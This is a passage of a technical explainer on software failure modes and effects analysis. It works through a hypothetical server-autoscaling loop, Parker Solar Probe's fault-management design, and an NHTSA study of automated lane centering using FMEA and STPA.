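ECSS lists several benefits of a software FMEA. The analysis is systematic, can find software-caused failures that the system-level analysis missed, and shows which components deserve the most testing. It also helps the team make and justify design decisions, and can use the same tools as other FMEAs, with some adaptation. Its drawbacks are that it is slow and tedious, ignores combinations of failures, and requires people who understand reliability, software and the operation of the system. NASA adds that the result depends on the analyst's knowledge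 and on accurate documentation, and that an incomplete list of failure modes is of questionable benefit. Both assessments are practitioners' judgments rather than measurements, but they largely agree.

NASA expects the analysis to be most useful during requirements and design, even though the team is still guessing about some of the components then. By the time the team knows the components well, changing the design is often too expensive. The FAA also favors starting early and updating the analysis as the design changes.

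To limit the work, SAE suggests analyzing only the software whose correct operation is crucial. This works only if a barrier keeps failures in other software from reaching the crucial software. In a scaling loop, the component that collects load readings has to be in the analysis because its failures change the number of servers, even though it may look like a minor reporting tool.

### The loop and its rule

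Take a larger version of the online shop from the earlier sections, now with 10 servers. All numbers in the example are illustrative. Load means the share of a server's capacity for handling requests that is in use. Once a minute, the loop measures the average load and applies this rule:

new count = current count × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

If the load is 90% and the target is 60%, the new count is 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15. The customers' requests amount to nine servers' worth of work, so 15 servers run at the 60% target. The next calculation gives 15 again, so the count stops changing.

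Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, uses this rule to adjust the number of running copies of a program, called pods. According to its documentation, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it repeats the calculation every 15 seconds by default and makes no change when the measured load is within 10% of the target.

NASA advises analysts to write down their ground rules and assumptions before they start, so that colleagues can challenge them. For the shop, they are:

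- The loop may run no fewer than 2 servers and no more than 60.
- The servers are identical, and each takes three minutes to start.
- The amount of work stays constant while the analyst traces a failure.
- Another team runs a cost-saving loop that can also add and remove these servers.

### Following a failure round the loop

Suppose the reading sticks at 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table below ignores the three-minute start and treats new servers as ready by the next cycle.

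| Cycle | Servers | Real load | Reading | New count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 60% | 90% | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 39% | 90% | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | 26% | 90% | 53 |

In the first cycle, the reading and the result are both correct, so an analyst who traced the failure through the loop only once would enter "no effect". The damage begins in the second cycle, when the loop multiplies the already increased server count again, using a load reading that is now out of date. Each further cycle increases the count by half, until it reaches the limit of 60. The rule works only if adding servers lowers the reading, which cannot happen when the reading is stuck.

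A reading that sticks at a low value does more harm. Suppose the shop is quiet, with 10 servers at 30% load. The loop correctly reduces the count to 5, which brings the real load to 60%. If the reading stays at 30%, the loop then cuts the count to 3 and then to 2. The work still requires 3 servers at full load, so the shop has no spare capacity after the second cycle and turns customers away after the third.

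A missing reading can take effect faster. If the collector records zero when it receives no reading, the rule gives 10 × 0 ÷ 60 = 0, and the loop immediately cuts the shop to its minimum of 2 servers, although the load needs 9.

The loss of only some readings is harder to notice. Suppose 10 servers run at 90% but four don't report. If the missing readings count as zeros, the average is 54% and the new count is 9, so the loop removes a server when it should add five. If it removes one of the six that do report, the other nine run at full capacity. The average becomes 56% and the rule gives 9 again, so the count stays there. The operator's dashboard shows a load just below the target even though all nine servers are full.

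When readings are missing, Kubernetes instead calculates first from the readings it has, which here call for more servers. It then repeats the calculation with the missing loads set to zero. If the second result reverses the direction of scaling or falls within the tolerance, Kubernetes changes nothing. Here the second average is 54%, so the count stays at 10. If the available readings call for fewer servers, Kubernetes sets the missing loads to the target, which makes the cut smaller.

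This policy prevents the wrong cut, but it leaves 10 servers at 90% when the shop needs 15. Users can find this kind of failure confusing. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot horizontal Pod autoscaling* lists symptoms of a scaling problem, including metric values that show as "unknown" and a count that does not rise despite high processor use.

### Failure modes and effects

The left half of the worksheet can now separate what happens in the first cycle from what happens later. The table rates severity from 1 to 10 and, when one failure mode has several possible effects, uses the highest rating, as ECSS does in its rules for analyzing processes. Row 1 is therefore rated 8 for the reading that sticks low.

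| Row | Part of the loop | Failure mode | First cycle | Later cycles | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Monitor | The last load reading repeats | None, if the reading was correct when it stuck | Stuck at 90%: 15, 23, 35, 53 servers. Stuck at 30%: 5, 3, 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Monitor | The collector records missing readings as zero | Count falls, in the worst case to 2 | Count stays too low while the average looks healthy | 8 |
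| 3 | Analysis | An AI model reports a surge in customers with 97% confidence, but the database is failing | The loop adds servers | The new servers send the database more requests at once, pages slow further, and the loop adds more servers | 8 |
| 4 | Plan | The rule counts servers that are still starting but leaves their load out of the average | 15 servers, which is correct | The loop orders 23, then 35, before the first new server is ready | 5 |
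| 5 | Execution | The order "add five servers" runs twice | 20 servers instead of 15 | Load falls to 45%, and the rule returns the count to 15 | 3 |
| 6 | Shared knowledge | An engineer enters the target as 6% instead of 60% | The rule gives 150, and the limit stops it at 60 | Count stays at 60 | 5 |
| 7 | Second loop | The cost-saving loop uses a target of 75% | It reduces 15 servers to 12 | The count alternates between 15 and 12 | 5 |
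| 8 | Whole loop | The machine that runs the loop breaks down | None; the shop keeps its current servers | The shop does not grow when the next surge comes | 7 |

Row 3 is the most dangerous kind of loop failure, because the repair makes the symptom worse and the worse symptom seems to confirm the diagnosis. A slow database keeps each request open longer, so the measured load rises even if the number of customers does not. The higher load then counts as more evidence of a surge. The 97% confidence offers no protection because it comes from the same model. If the training data labeled many database failures as surges, the model will assign high confidence to the same wrong diagnosis.

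The duplicate order in row 5 looks bad in the first cycle but needs no separate repair, because the next measurement corrects it. An analyst who looked only one cycle ahead would rate row 5 too high and row 1 too low.

Rows 4 and 7 contain no broken component. In row 4, the first five added servers take three minutes to start, and the average load covers only the 10 already working. The average therefore stays at 90%, and the loop requests more servers each minute. Kubernetes avoids this by treating pods that are not yet ready as having zero load. With 10 servers at 90% and five at zero, the average is 60%, so the loop keeps the total at 15.

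In row 7, each loop reaches its own target by reversing the other's change. At 60% load, the cost-saving loop calculates 15 × 60 ÷ 75 = 12. At 75% load, the scaling loop calculates 12 × 75 ÷ 60 = 15. Analyzing either loop alone would not show the problem, so the ground rules have to mention the second loop and somebody has to trace both together.

### Choosing the response by fault class

The right half of the worksheet covers detection and response. The response depends on the class of fault behind the failure, because a restart clears some faults but not others. ECSS asks for separate analyses of transient errors, which do not recur after a restart, and permanent ones, since the corrective actions can differ. The table uses the dependability taxonomy's terms from the previous section, including the distinction between solid faults, which engineers can reproduce, and elusive ones.

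| Row | Fault class | Detector | Response | Why this class calls for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Development, elusive: the collector hangs under rare conditions | A freshness check rejects readings more than two minutes old | Restart the collector; until it works, calculate the load from another source | The rare conditions have probably passed, so a restart is likely to work |
| 2 | Development, solid: the code turns every blank into a zero | Compare the number of readings with the number of servers | Remove no servers until all readings arrive; have a programmer correct the code | The next blank will produce another zero, so a restart changes nothing |
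| 3 | Development, solid: the training data had wrong labels | Compare the diagnosis with the database's own response times; check whether pages get faster after the repair | After one failed repair, remove the added servers and call an engineer | The model gives the same answer to the same data, so asking it again adds nothing |
| 4 | Development, solid: the design ignores starting time | Compare the number of servers ordered with the number ready | Hold the count until the servers are ready; change the rule to include them at zero load | No part is broken, so there is nothing to restart or replace |
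| 5 | Operational, external, transient: the network loses the provider's confirmation | Compare the actual count with the planned count | Retry, but order a total ("run 15") instead of a change ("add five") | The disturbance passes, so a retry should work if repeating the order does no harm |
| 6 | Operational, human-made, nonmalicious, permanent | Check each new setting against an allowed range; raise an alarm at any sudden large change in the count | Restore the previous settings | The previous settings worked, and a restart would load the wrong ones again |
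| 7 | Development, solid: two sets of requirements conflict | Count how often the number of servers changes direction | Suspend the cost-saving loop; give one loop authority over the count | Each loop works as designed, so a replacement would do the same |
| 8 | Physical, natural, permanent | A watchdog, which is a timer that raises an alarm unless the loop regularly resets it | Start a standby copy on another machine | Broken hardware does not recover by itself, and the second machine does not share the damage |

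In row 1, the other source is the load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers. It keeps its own count of open requests, so the loop can estimate the load without the collector.

Rows 1 and 2 show why the cause column matters. Both start with a bad load reading from the same collector, but a restart is a sensible first step for the hang and useless for the zeros. If the loop cannot distinguish the two faults, it can restart the collector once and treat a repeated failure as evidence of a solid fault. While it waits, it should not remove any servers, because the shop can tolerate a few minutes of excess capacity more easily than a sudden shortage.

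Kubernetes has a similar preference built in. By default, it won't reduce the count below the highest count it calculated in the past five minutes. A brief false low reading therefore doesn't reduce the count. A reading that stays low for longer than five minutes still can, so the delay gives other detectors time to work but doesn't replace them. The limit on increases is looser, since the default settings let the count at least double every 15 seconds. At that pace, the sequence from 10 servers to 53 could take less than a minute.

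For the wrong diagnosis in row 3, directly measuring the database's response time is a better check than asking a second model, because the measurement doesn't depend on the model's training data. A second model helps only if it fails on different cases, and two models trained on the same mislabeled data will probably fail on the same ones. Ordinary software has the same problem. ECSS warns that any component shared by a spacecraft's normal and safe-mode software could cause both to fail together. It also describes running several independently written versions of a program to protect against faults as controversial, and its standards do not list this among their recommended methods.

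Some detectors need their own rows. In the FAA's sample worksheet, a watchdog timer protects the rocket's main computer by triggering a restart. The next row covers failure of the watchdog itself, and one remedy it lists is to give the watchdog and the computer separate power supplies. The shop's watchdog should likewise run on a different machine from the loop, or the breakdown in row 8 would disable both.

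### The ratings before and after a freshness check

Suppose that the shop's team uses the RPN despite the objections to it. Before the team adds the freshness check, it rates the stale reading in row 1 as follows:

severity 8 × occurrence 3 × detection 7 = 168

Detection gets a 7 because nothing in the loop distinguishes an old reading from a new one, and an operator might notice only when the shop slows down. The team then has each server attach the time of measurement to its reading, and the loop rejects any reading more than two minutes old:

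severity 8 × occurrence 3 × detection 2 = 48

Only the detection rating changes. The collector still hangs as often, so occurrence stays at 3. Severity stays at 8 because the check does not make an undetected stale reading any less harmful. Under ECSS, teams rate severity without considering existing protections, so they can't lower a failure's severity just because they trust a safeguard.

The RPN has fallen by 71%, but the risk has not necessarily fallen by the same proportion, because the ratings are only ranks. The occurrence rating of 3 is a guess of the kind that the space guidance advises against. Yet if the team followed that guidance and rated severity alone, the row would show an 8 both before and after the check, which would hide the improvement. The team could instead record that the loop now detects a stale reading within two minutes.

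In an ECSS process analysis, analysts rate a failure mode again on the same worksheet as if the recommended change were already in place. They repeat this until the result is acceptable or they can show that no further reduction is feasible. Because the second rating is a forecast, the team still has to stop the collector on purpose and see whether the check detects that it has stopped.

The check can also miss old readings. If the collector attaches the current time to an old value, the value will look fresh, so the timestamp must come from the server that made the measurement.

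NASA warns that fixes often introduce more errors, and asks analysts to re-examine the changed design. The freshness check, which catches bad readings that previously went unnoticed, can also reject good ones. If a server's clock runs three minutes slow, its newest reading looks three minutes old and the loop rejects it. If all the servers take their time from one faulty clock, the loop rejects every reading. The worksheet needs a row for this new failure mode, with a detector that compares the servers' clocks with an independent one.

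### The time budget

A detection rating of 2 means that the loop is likely to notice the failure. It does not tell the team whether the loop will notice in time. ECSS covers this with a separate requirement: analysts must identify every failure whose detection and recovery take longer than the time to an irreversible consequence, and recommend a correction. For the shop, this means that

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

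The time to harm is measured from the start of the failure, not from the alarm. ECSS calls it the propagation time and asks for it during preliminary design, when the team can still change the architecture.

Suppose that the load reading sticks at 60% just as a sale begins. Since 60% is the target, the loop does nothing while the real load climbs. Unhandled orders pile up in a queue, and after 300 seconds the queue is full and the shop starts to lose orders. The recovery has three parts:

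- *Detection, 120 seconds:* the freshness check rejects the reading once it is two minutes old.
- *Decision, 60 seconds:* the loop may have to wait up to a minute for its next cycle, when it calculates the load from the load balancer's count and finds that it needs more servers.
- *Action, 180 seconds:* the new servers take three minutes to start.

The total is 360 seconds, a minute more than the shop has. Every part of the recovery works as designed, and the shop still loses orders. The team considers two repairs:

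| Design | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Time left before harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 120 s | 60 s | 180 s | 360 s | None; 60 s too late |
| Stricter freshness limit | 60 s | 60 s | 180 s | 300 s | 0 s |
| Spare servers already running | 120 s | 60 s | 30 s | 210 s | 90 s |

The stricter limit costs nothing but leaves no margin. It would also cause false alarms, because readings arrive once a minute and the loop would reject any that came slightly late. Spare servers cost money while they sit idle, but they shorten the longest step, since the loop only has to direct customers to them. The team chooses the spares and keeps enough to handle the largest surge it expects.

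These figures have to be worst cases. If 30 seconds is only the average time to bring in the spares, many recoveries will take longer, and recovery often happens when the system is under strain. The team should measure each step during a simulated surge, with the collector stopped.

The remaining 90 seconds are not enough for a second attempt. Suppose a failing database, rather than a sale, is filling the queue, and the AI model from row 3 again reports a surge. The loop adds the spare servers by second 210, but the queue keeps growing. Even if the loop detected the mistake immediately, another decision and action would take 60 + 30 = 90 seconds, bringing the total to 300. The worksheet therefore needs a faster response for a failed first repair, such as a page telling new customers to wait, and the loop should switch it on without another diagnosis from the model.

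## Parker Solar Probe: recovery responses derived from the failure table

The online shop is invented, but engineers have designed real recovery systems from an FMEA. The best-documented case is Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft launched in August 2018 to study the Sun's outer atmosphere by flying through it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) designed, built and operates it. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz et al., 2019) describes how APL's reliability engineers expanded the mission's FMEA so that the fault management team, which designs the probe's responses to failures, could work from it directly. Much of the detail below comes from design documents dated May 2013, when the mission was called Solar Probe Plus. The design was still preliminary, and some of its figures changed later.

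### Why the probe has to recover alone

The probe's heat shield faces the Sun and keeps almost everything else on the probe in shadow. At the probe's closest approach, sunlight is about 475 times as strong as at Earth. According to Melin (2019), in *Parker Solar Probe Mission Briefing*, the parts behind the shield need to stay near room temperature and would not survive outside its shadow. If the probe's pointing drifts by a few degrees, sunlight gets past the edge of the shield. The project calls this an "umbra violation", after the umbra, the part of a shadow that no direct light reaches.

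The solar panels must stay partly in sunlight to produce power. Near the Sun, the probe folds its two panel wings back until only their tips are in the light, and pumps water through them to remove heat. Turning a wing by a tenth of a degree changes the heat load by about 2% of what the cooling system can handle, so a small error in the angle can overheat the panels or leave the probe short of power.

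Operators on Earth cannot correct such errors in time. A radio signal from near the Sun takes about eight minutes to arrive, and often there is no signal at all. *Fault Management Peer Review Day 1* (Kubota, 2013), a set of design review slides, gives 34 days as the longest expected break in communication. The slides also require the probe to relieve an overheating cooling system within 28 seconds when it is closest to the Sun.

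To meet these demands, the probe has three main processors: one in control, a hot spare that can take over immediately, and a backup. Two would have been enough to survive one failure, but the designers did not count a processor reset as a failure. They wanted the probe to keep pointing correctly through a reset even if another processor had already failed.

### Expanding the table

The FMEA started from the Department of Defense standard. To collect failure modes, the reliability engineers compared the design with that of an earlier APL mission, the Van Allen Probes, and then met the lead engineer of each subsystem several times. In the later meetings, they asked how each failure could be observed and what could be done about it. These meetings avoided the separation between analysts and designers that, according to the standard's foreword, leads to weak results.

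The team then added the columns below. Telemetry means the measurements that a spacecraft collects about its own condition.

| Part of the table | Added column | What the team recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects | Exposure to the Sun | Whether the failure could lead to direct sunlight on unshielded parts, and how |
| Detection | Type of management | Active if the probe monitors for this exact failure; passive if it could detect the failure but does not monitor for it; none if the project accepts the risk |
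| Detection | Observer | Whether anything can observe the failure, and if so whether it is hardware, flight software, the onboard autonomy rules or people on the ground |
| Detection | Telemetry | Which measurements a diagnosis needs, and the path they take |
| Detection | Time to detect | One figure for the component and one for the whole spacecraft |
| Response | Level | Local, spacecraft-wide, inside an instrument, or none |
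| Response | Action | What should happen, and which hardware, software or people should do it |
| Response | Time to respond | How long the response takes to start, and how long the fix takes |
| Response | Ground steps | What operators need to do, with ideas for contingency plans |

An ordinary FMEA lets an analyst write "detected by telemetry" in one cell. These columns require the analyst to name the measurement and check that the component meant to act on it receives it in time.

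One example in the project's own worksheet, Solar Probe Plus (2013), is a main processor that produces no output. The possible causes are a failed power supply, broken hardware, or software that hangs. The processor cannot recognize its own failure, so the hot spare's software and a hardware timer watch for it. The response is handled locally by separate control hardware, which puts the hot spare in charge. The exposure column lists sunlight as a danger only if the switch takes too long. A note adds that a reboot might fix the hang, in which case the processor could be kept as a spare.

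The team also added rows to the failure table for components that worked but did not receive an input they needed, such as power, a timing pulse or data from another unit. In a few cases it examined two failures together, using a separate probabilistic risk assessment to help choose the pairs.

In one of the missing-input rows, the recovery system itself fails. If the hot spare stops receiving the probe's time signal, it could register the main processor as failed and request its replacement. The next spare could then do the same to the new main processor, and the three processors would keep rotating even though the original was healthy. Another row lists an "evil" hot spare, but the rest of that row was still empty in May 2013.

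### Severity of backups and monitors

A plain severity rating can make redundant parts look unimportant. If one of three processors fails and another takes over, the mission loses nothing immediately, so an analyst could reasonably rate the effect as minor. But every backup would get the same low rating, even when losing all of them would destroy the spacecraft.

The Parker team therefore split its top two severity categories. Category 1 covers loss of life, serious injury or loss of the spacecraft, and category 2 covers loss of three or more mission objectives. Each has two variants:

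- *1R and 2R* are for redundant parts. The number gives the severity if all the equivalent parts failed.
- *1S and 2S* are for safety monitors. The number gives the severity of the hazard that a failed monitor could miss.

Category 3 (loss of any mission objective) and category 4 (little or no loss) have no variants. The letters show that a part has a backup now and that the part will become more important once that backup is gone.

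In the 2013 worksheet, a watchdog timer that fails to restart a hung processor is rated 2S/R, because the timer is both a monitor and part of a redundant unit. A timer that restarts a healthy processor is rated 2R if this causes the loss of the processor, and 3 if the processor can keep running without the timer. The processors themselves are rated 2R, which seems low. By the project's own definition they would be 1R, because a probe with no working processor could not keep its shield toward the Sun. The categories depend on an analyst's judgment about what happens when the last backup fails.

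### Inverting the table

An FMEA is organized by component, which suits the engineers who build the components. It is less convenient for designing automatic recovery, because the onboard software starts with a symptom rather than a known broken part. The May 2013 worksheet was 317 pages long, so failures that produce the same symptom could be a hundred pages apart.

In the second step, the team sorted the table by effect, so that each effect was listed with every failure mode that could cause it. Jones and colleagues call the result an effects and failure modes analysis. Its columns list the effect, its causes, the telemetry that would reveal it, and up to three responses in order. The example below combines entries from several of the 2013 documents, including NASA's *FM Peer Review Day 2*.

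| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Effect | The probe turns so far that sunlight may reach unshielded parts |
| Cause | A storm of solar particles blinds the star trackers for so long that the gyroscopes' estimate of direction drifts |
| Cause | An electronics fault leaves a thruster or a reaction wheel running |
| Cause | The main processor fails and the hot spare takes over too late |
| Telemetry | Light on the solar limb sensors, which sit where sunlight reaches them before any other protected part |
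| First response | At the first light, the pointing software tries to regain control |
| Second response | If the angle keeps growing, the probe enters a safe mode |

The three causes have little in common, since one is natural and temporary, one is a hardware fault and one is a recovery that came too late. An engineer with a week and full records could probably tell them apart, but the probe has only seconds to respond and may have no evidence beyond light on a sensor. It therefore needs a response that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Listing the causes together lets the designers look for a response that works for all three.

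The list also makes gaps easier to find. The team re-examined the causes of each effect for completeness, which is a more focused check than asking whether the FMEA as a whole has left anything out. Fault tree analysis also works from an effect back to its causes, but the inverted table starts with all the causes that the component engineers have already identified.

### Responses built on symptoms

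For the third step, the team designed each response around the telemetry the probe would have at the time of the failure. It then linked the responses to the rows of the FMEA, so that a row without a response would stand out. Kubota's slides list three further checks: whether the response finishes before the damage is done, whether two responses could combine to put the probe in a bad state, and whether every credible fault has some mitigation.

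The probe's pointing, power and cooling depend closely on one another, so a single pointing fault can risk moving the probe out of its heat shield's shadow and overheat the solar panels at the same time. If each symptom had its own emergency response, there would be a high risk of several starting at once and interfering with one another. The designers therefore gave all the critical power and thermal symptoms the same response. The probe switches to another processor and to the backup set of electronics, turns off the instruments, and moves the panel wings to an angle that takes in less heat.

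In the dependability taxonomy's terms, this is reconfiguration without diagnosis. The probe does not determine which unit has failed, but replaces most of the suspects together. The 2013 estimate for the sequence was 5.4 seconds, within an allowance of 10:

- about 1.8 seconds to confirm the symptom and issue the command
- about 1.5 seconds to change processors
- about 1.3 seconds to start the backup electronics
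- about 0.8 seconds to find the wings' position and order them to move

The shared response makes exceptions for components that a restart could harm, although restarting everything would have been simpler. A cooling pump that has just taken over from a failed one should keep running while the panels are overheating. Star trackers lose their previous estimate of direction when the power goes off, so the probe restarts them only if the limb sensors have detected sunlight, which suggests that the trackers' data were already wrong. Designers therefore still need to analyze individual components when they use a shared response, and they can use the failure table to identify which units a restart could harm.

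### Local responses and three safe modes

Most failures should not lead to an emergency. If the probe can trace a fault to one subsystem, it responds locally and stays in operational mode, which has three levels. At the lowest level, it controls its wings automatically but keeps the instruments off. It moves up when the battery can power the instruments again, and reaches the highest level when it can also fully control its pointing. Switching main processors moves it down from the highest level but does not end the mission's work.

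Nine critical fault conditions trigger a safe mode, in which the probe protects itself and gives up other activities. The preliminary design had seven, and the final design added too little and too much sunlight on the panels. The conditions in the table come from Jones and colleagues, and the responses come from the 2013 slides.

| Safe mode | Conditions | Main response | How it ended in the 2013 design |
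| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar array | Near-exposure to sunlight; wrong pointing in the outer part of the orbit; too hot; too cold; too much sunlight; too little sunlight; low battery | Change processor and electronics, turn off instruments, move the wings | Automatically, after a few minutes |
| Standby | Too many changes of main processor | Stop changing processors unless one no longer responds; change electronics | By command from Earth |
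| Earth acquisition | No command from Earth for a set time | Restart the radios, try different radios and antennas, then change processor and electronics, then rotate the probe | By command from Earth |

The solar array mode is unusual because it must be temporary. Inside about a third of Earth's distance from the Sun, no fixed wing angle both keeps the cooling system within its limits and leaves room for pointing errors. The wings therefore move to a low-heat position for a few minutes and then return to automatic control. If they stayed there, the cooling system could become too cold or the battery could run down. According to Melin's briefing, the probe as a whole also has no safe mode without automatic pointing and power management. Part of the automation must therefore keep working even while the probe recovers from an automation failure.

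Standby mode sets a recovery budget, a fixed limit on how much automatic recovery a system may attempt before it stops or calls a person. Switching processors is a good response when one is broken, but it doesn't fix a fault that all three share, and when the time signal is lost, the switching itself is the problem. After too many switches, the probe stops and waits for instructions.

All nine conditions describe a state of the spacecraft without specifying its cause, so the safe modes can respond to failures that nobody listed. Jones and colleagues define a critical fault as one that the team has not identified in advance and the probe has not diagnosed in flight, and describe the system-wide response as protection against "unknown unknowns". For example, if an unforeseen failure drains the battery, the low-battery condition still triggers the response.

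This is a good answer to one of FMEA's basic limits, that the table contains only the failures somebody thought of. But it works only if the failure produces one of the nine conditions early enough for the response to help. An unlisted fault that quietly corrupted scientific data would trigger no response. The response also has to suit the failure. Changing processors, for example, would not remove a software design fault they all shared.

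### Older practice at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Safe modes were standard long before Parker. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), a practice sheet based on missions such as Voyager and Galileo, calls for a safe state that a spacecraft can typically hold for two weeks. The spacecraft handles a fault itself only if operators cannot reasonably do so, or if the fault needs a response within those two weeks. Either way, operators on the ground diagnose the fault and restore normal operations.

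Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual general-purpose version. The spacecraft turns off whatever it does not need, moves to a thermally safe position, switches to an antenna that needs less precise pointing, and waits. If the Saturn probe Cassini heard nothing from Earth for several days, it made a series of changes to its radio equipment, pausing for hours after each one to give operators time to make contact. Parker's Earth acquisition mode follows the same pattern. Its solar array mode had to be different because the probe cannot wait even an hour near the Sun.

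In the older practice, engineers could also use FMEA to verify fault protection's assumption that a failure could not spread to a backup unit or block the switch to it. They had good reason to check, because the 1995 sheet reports "numerous instances" of supposedly redundant systems that failed to switch over. The Parker team also used the analysis to decide what the spacecraft should observe and do.

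Some of the older assumptions are convenient simplifications. Designers only needed to plan for one fault at a time, assuming that no second fault would occur until the response to the first was complete. Morgan adds that the spacecraft treats any further alarms during that period as symptoms of the first fault. To keep the software simple, fault protection usually did not have to cover design errors or operator mistakes, although the taxonomy's slides attribute a large share of failures in complex systems to these.

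### Limits and the flight record

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their FMEA, like others, misses most combinations of failures. Including selected pairs of failures reduces this problem only slightly. They also assume the worst effect of every failure, which they say can be "off-putting to the design engineers" but is worth the effort.

They are more confident about completeness, writing that the inverted table gave the team confidence that it had captured all potential failure modes. Sorting a table by effect can expose gaps, but it cannot prove that none remain, and the project would not have needed protection against unknown failures if the list had been complete. Their account documents the method well, but they did the work themselves, and they do not measure how much the method helped or say how many responses the team added or changed because of the analysis.

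The probe has outlasted its original mission plan. In August 2022, when the Sun was more active than forecasters had predicted, the probe's systems engineer told Johns Hopkins APL (2022) that it had come through the larger solar flares without a problem. On December 24, 2024, it passed 3.8 million miles from the Sun's surface, its closest approach until then. It was out of contact during the pass, and NASA (2025) reported afterward that the spacecraft and its instruments were healthy. It completed the last pass of the original plan in June 2025, again in good health, according to NASA's *Parker Solar Probe Completes 24th Close Approach to Sun* (2025). A year later, NASA's *Parker Solar Probe Makes 28th Close Pass of Sun* (2026) reported that the probe had again matched its record distance.

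In one publicly reported incident, in February 2023, the onboard autonomy turned off a particle detector while operators were installing a software update. The instrument's team found that the power had cycled before the update finished loading. The rest of the spacecraft stayed healthy, as the design intends for a local fault. But NASA expected the detector to remain off for several weeks, because only people on the ground could turn it back on and the positions of the Sun, Earth and probe prevented a good radio link.

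There appears to be no public report of the probe entering a safe mode, although the brief mission updates do not record everything that happens on board. Jones and colleagues wrote that the early passes proved the system's resilience, but the probe could have survived them because no critical fault occurred. If the safe modes have never been needed, the evidence that they work comes from analysis and ground tests.

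## Automated lane centering: two analyses of one control loop

A car's designers can usually plan to hand a problem to the driver, who may not be watching the road, whereas Parker Solar Probe's designers had to automate every urgent response because it carries no crew. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analyzed a design with a driver for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They applied both an FMEA and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the same control loop. STPA looks for unsafe commands instead of failed parts. The system is generic, so the results illustrate the methods but do not give failure rates for any real car.

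### The loop and its driver

Lane centering steers continuously to keep a car on a chosen path within its lane. The loop has the usual elements, plus a person:

- *Sensors:* cameras, sometimes with radar or laser sensors, find the lane markings. Other sensors measure the car's speed and how fast it is turning.
- *Controller:* a control module chooses a reference path, compares it with the car's position and heading, and calculates a correction. The path is not always the center of the lane, since on a curve it may run closer to the inside.
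- *Actuator:* the steering system turns the front wheels. A design can also turn the car by braking the wheels on one side, which could serve as a backup.
- *Driver:* the driver switches the system on and off and can override it. Sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver check for attention.

Designers may limit the steering force so that the driver can overpower the system, but the same limit can prevent the system from following sharp curves.

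The driver's duties depend on the level of automation, which the car industry numbers from 1 to 5. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver takes over when asked. Level 4 needs no driver in some conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

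Becker and colleagues split Level 2 into two cases because reports of misuse suggested that some drivers stop paying attention. One study they cite found that a distracted driver begins to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration. Others suggest that the driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road.

The split changes the safety ratings. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, analysts rate a hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved can avoid harm. Ratings run from A to D, the most demanding. At Level 2, leaving the lane because of too little steering is rated B if the driver is attentive and D if not. The car is identical in both cases, so the lower rating depends on the assumption that a human will act as the backup. A rating for the Boeing system in the next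 section depended on the same assumption.

### Failures of the parts

The FMEA identified 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults that could cause them:

| Part | Failure modes | Potential faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control module | 16 | 37 |
| Lane detection sensors | 6 | 22 |
| Driver awareness sensors | 2 | 23 |
| Driver's main on/off controls | 3 | 20 |
| Nine connected systems, such as steering, brakes and the dashboard display | 26 | 109 |
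| Total | 53 | 211 |

The counts partly reflect what the analysts chose to examine. The steering system has three failure modes but only one listed fault, because separate NHTSA reports cover steering in detail.

The worksheet has no occurrence or detection ratings. The design was only a concept, so the analysts had no data for rating occurrence and no existing safeguards to assess for detection. There was also little experience with such systems on the road. In the study's appendices, which NHTSA (2018) published separately under the same title, the analysts reviewed only 12 complaints from owners of cars with lane centering or similar systems. The most common complaint was that the system was unavailable or did not intervene when needed.

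### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, developed STPA from the idea that safety is a problem of control. On this view, an accident can happen because a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, even if every part is working. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe four steps:

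1. *Losses and hazards:* the analysts decide which losses to prevent, here a crash, and which hazards could lead to them, such as leaving the lane.
2. *Control structure:* they draw the loop, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. *Unsafe control actions:* for each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
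4. *Causes:* they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. A broken sensor is one possibility, but so are conflicting commands, inadequate requirements (which the dependability taxonomy also treats as faults), and a controller whose internal model of the situation is wrong.

Becker and colleagues examined six commands and identified 48 unsafe control actions, 27 by the control module and 21 by the driver. The control module can adjust the car's position, engage the system or disengage it. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off or resume steering.

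Whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Suppose the car has drifted left and steering right would bring it back to its path. Normally the correction is safe and withholding it is dangerous. But if another safety system is also commanding a move to the left, both choices are hazardous, because steering right interferes with that system and not steering right could let the car leave the lane. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance which command takes priority.

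A safeguard can also produce an unsafe action. Becker and colleagues assume that at Levels 1 and 2 the system disengages when it detects an inattentive driver, as products did at the time. According to one owner's manual, this may happen within five seconds. If the driver is still looking away when the system disengages, nobody is steering, even though the sensor correctly detected the inattention and the controller worked as designed.

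This is a good example of what STPA can find, but the team also found it with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), according to the appendices that NHTSA published. In a HAZOP, analysts apply prompts such as "less than intended" to each function. The team even classified a failure to disengage as not hazardous in the HAZOP, provided that the alerts to the driver worked.

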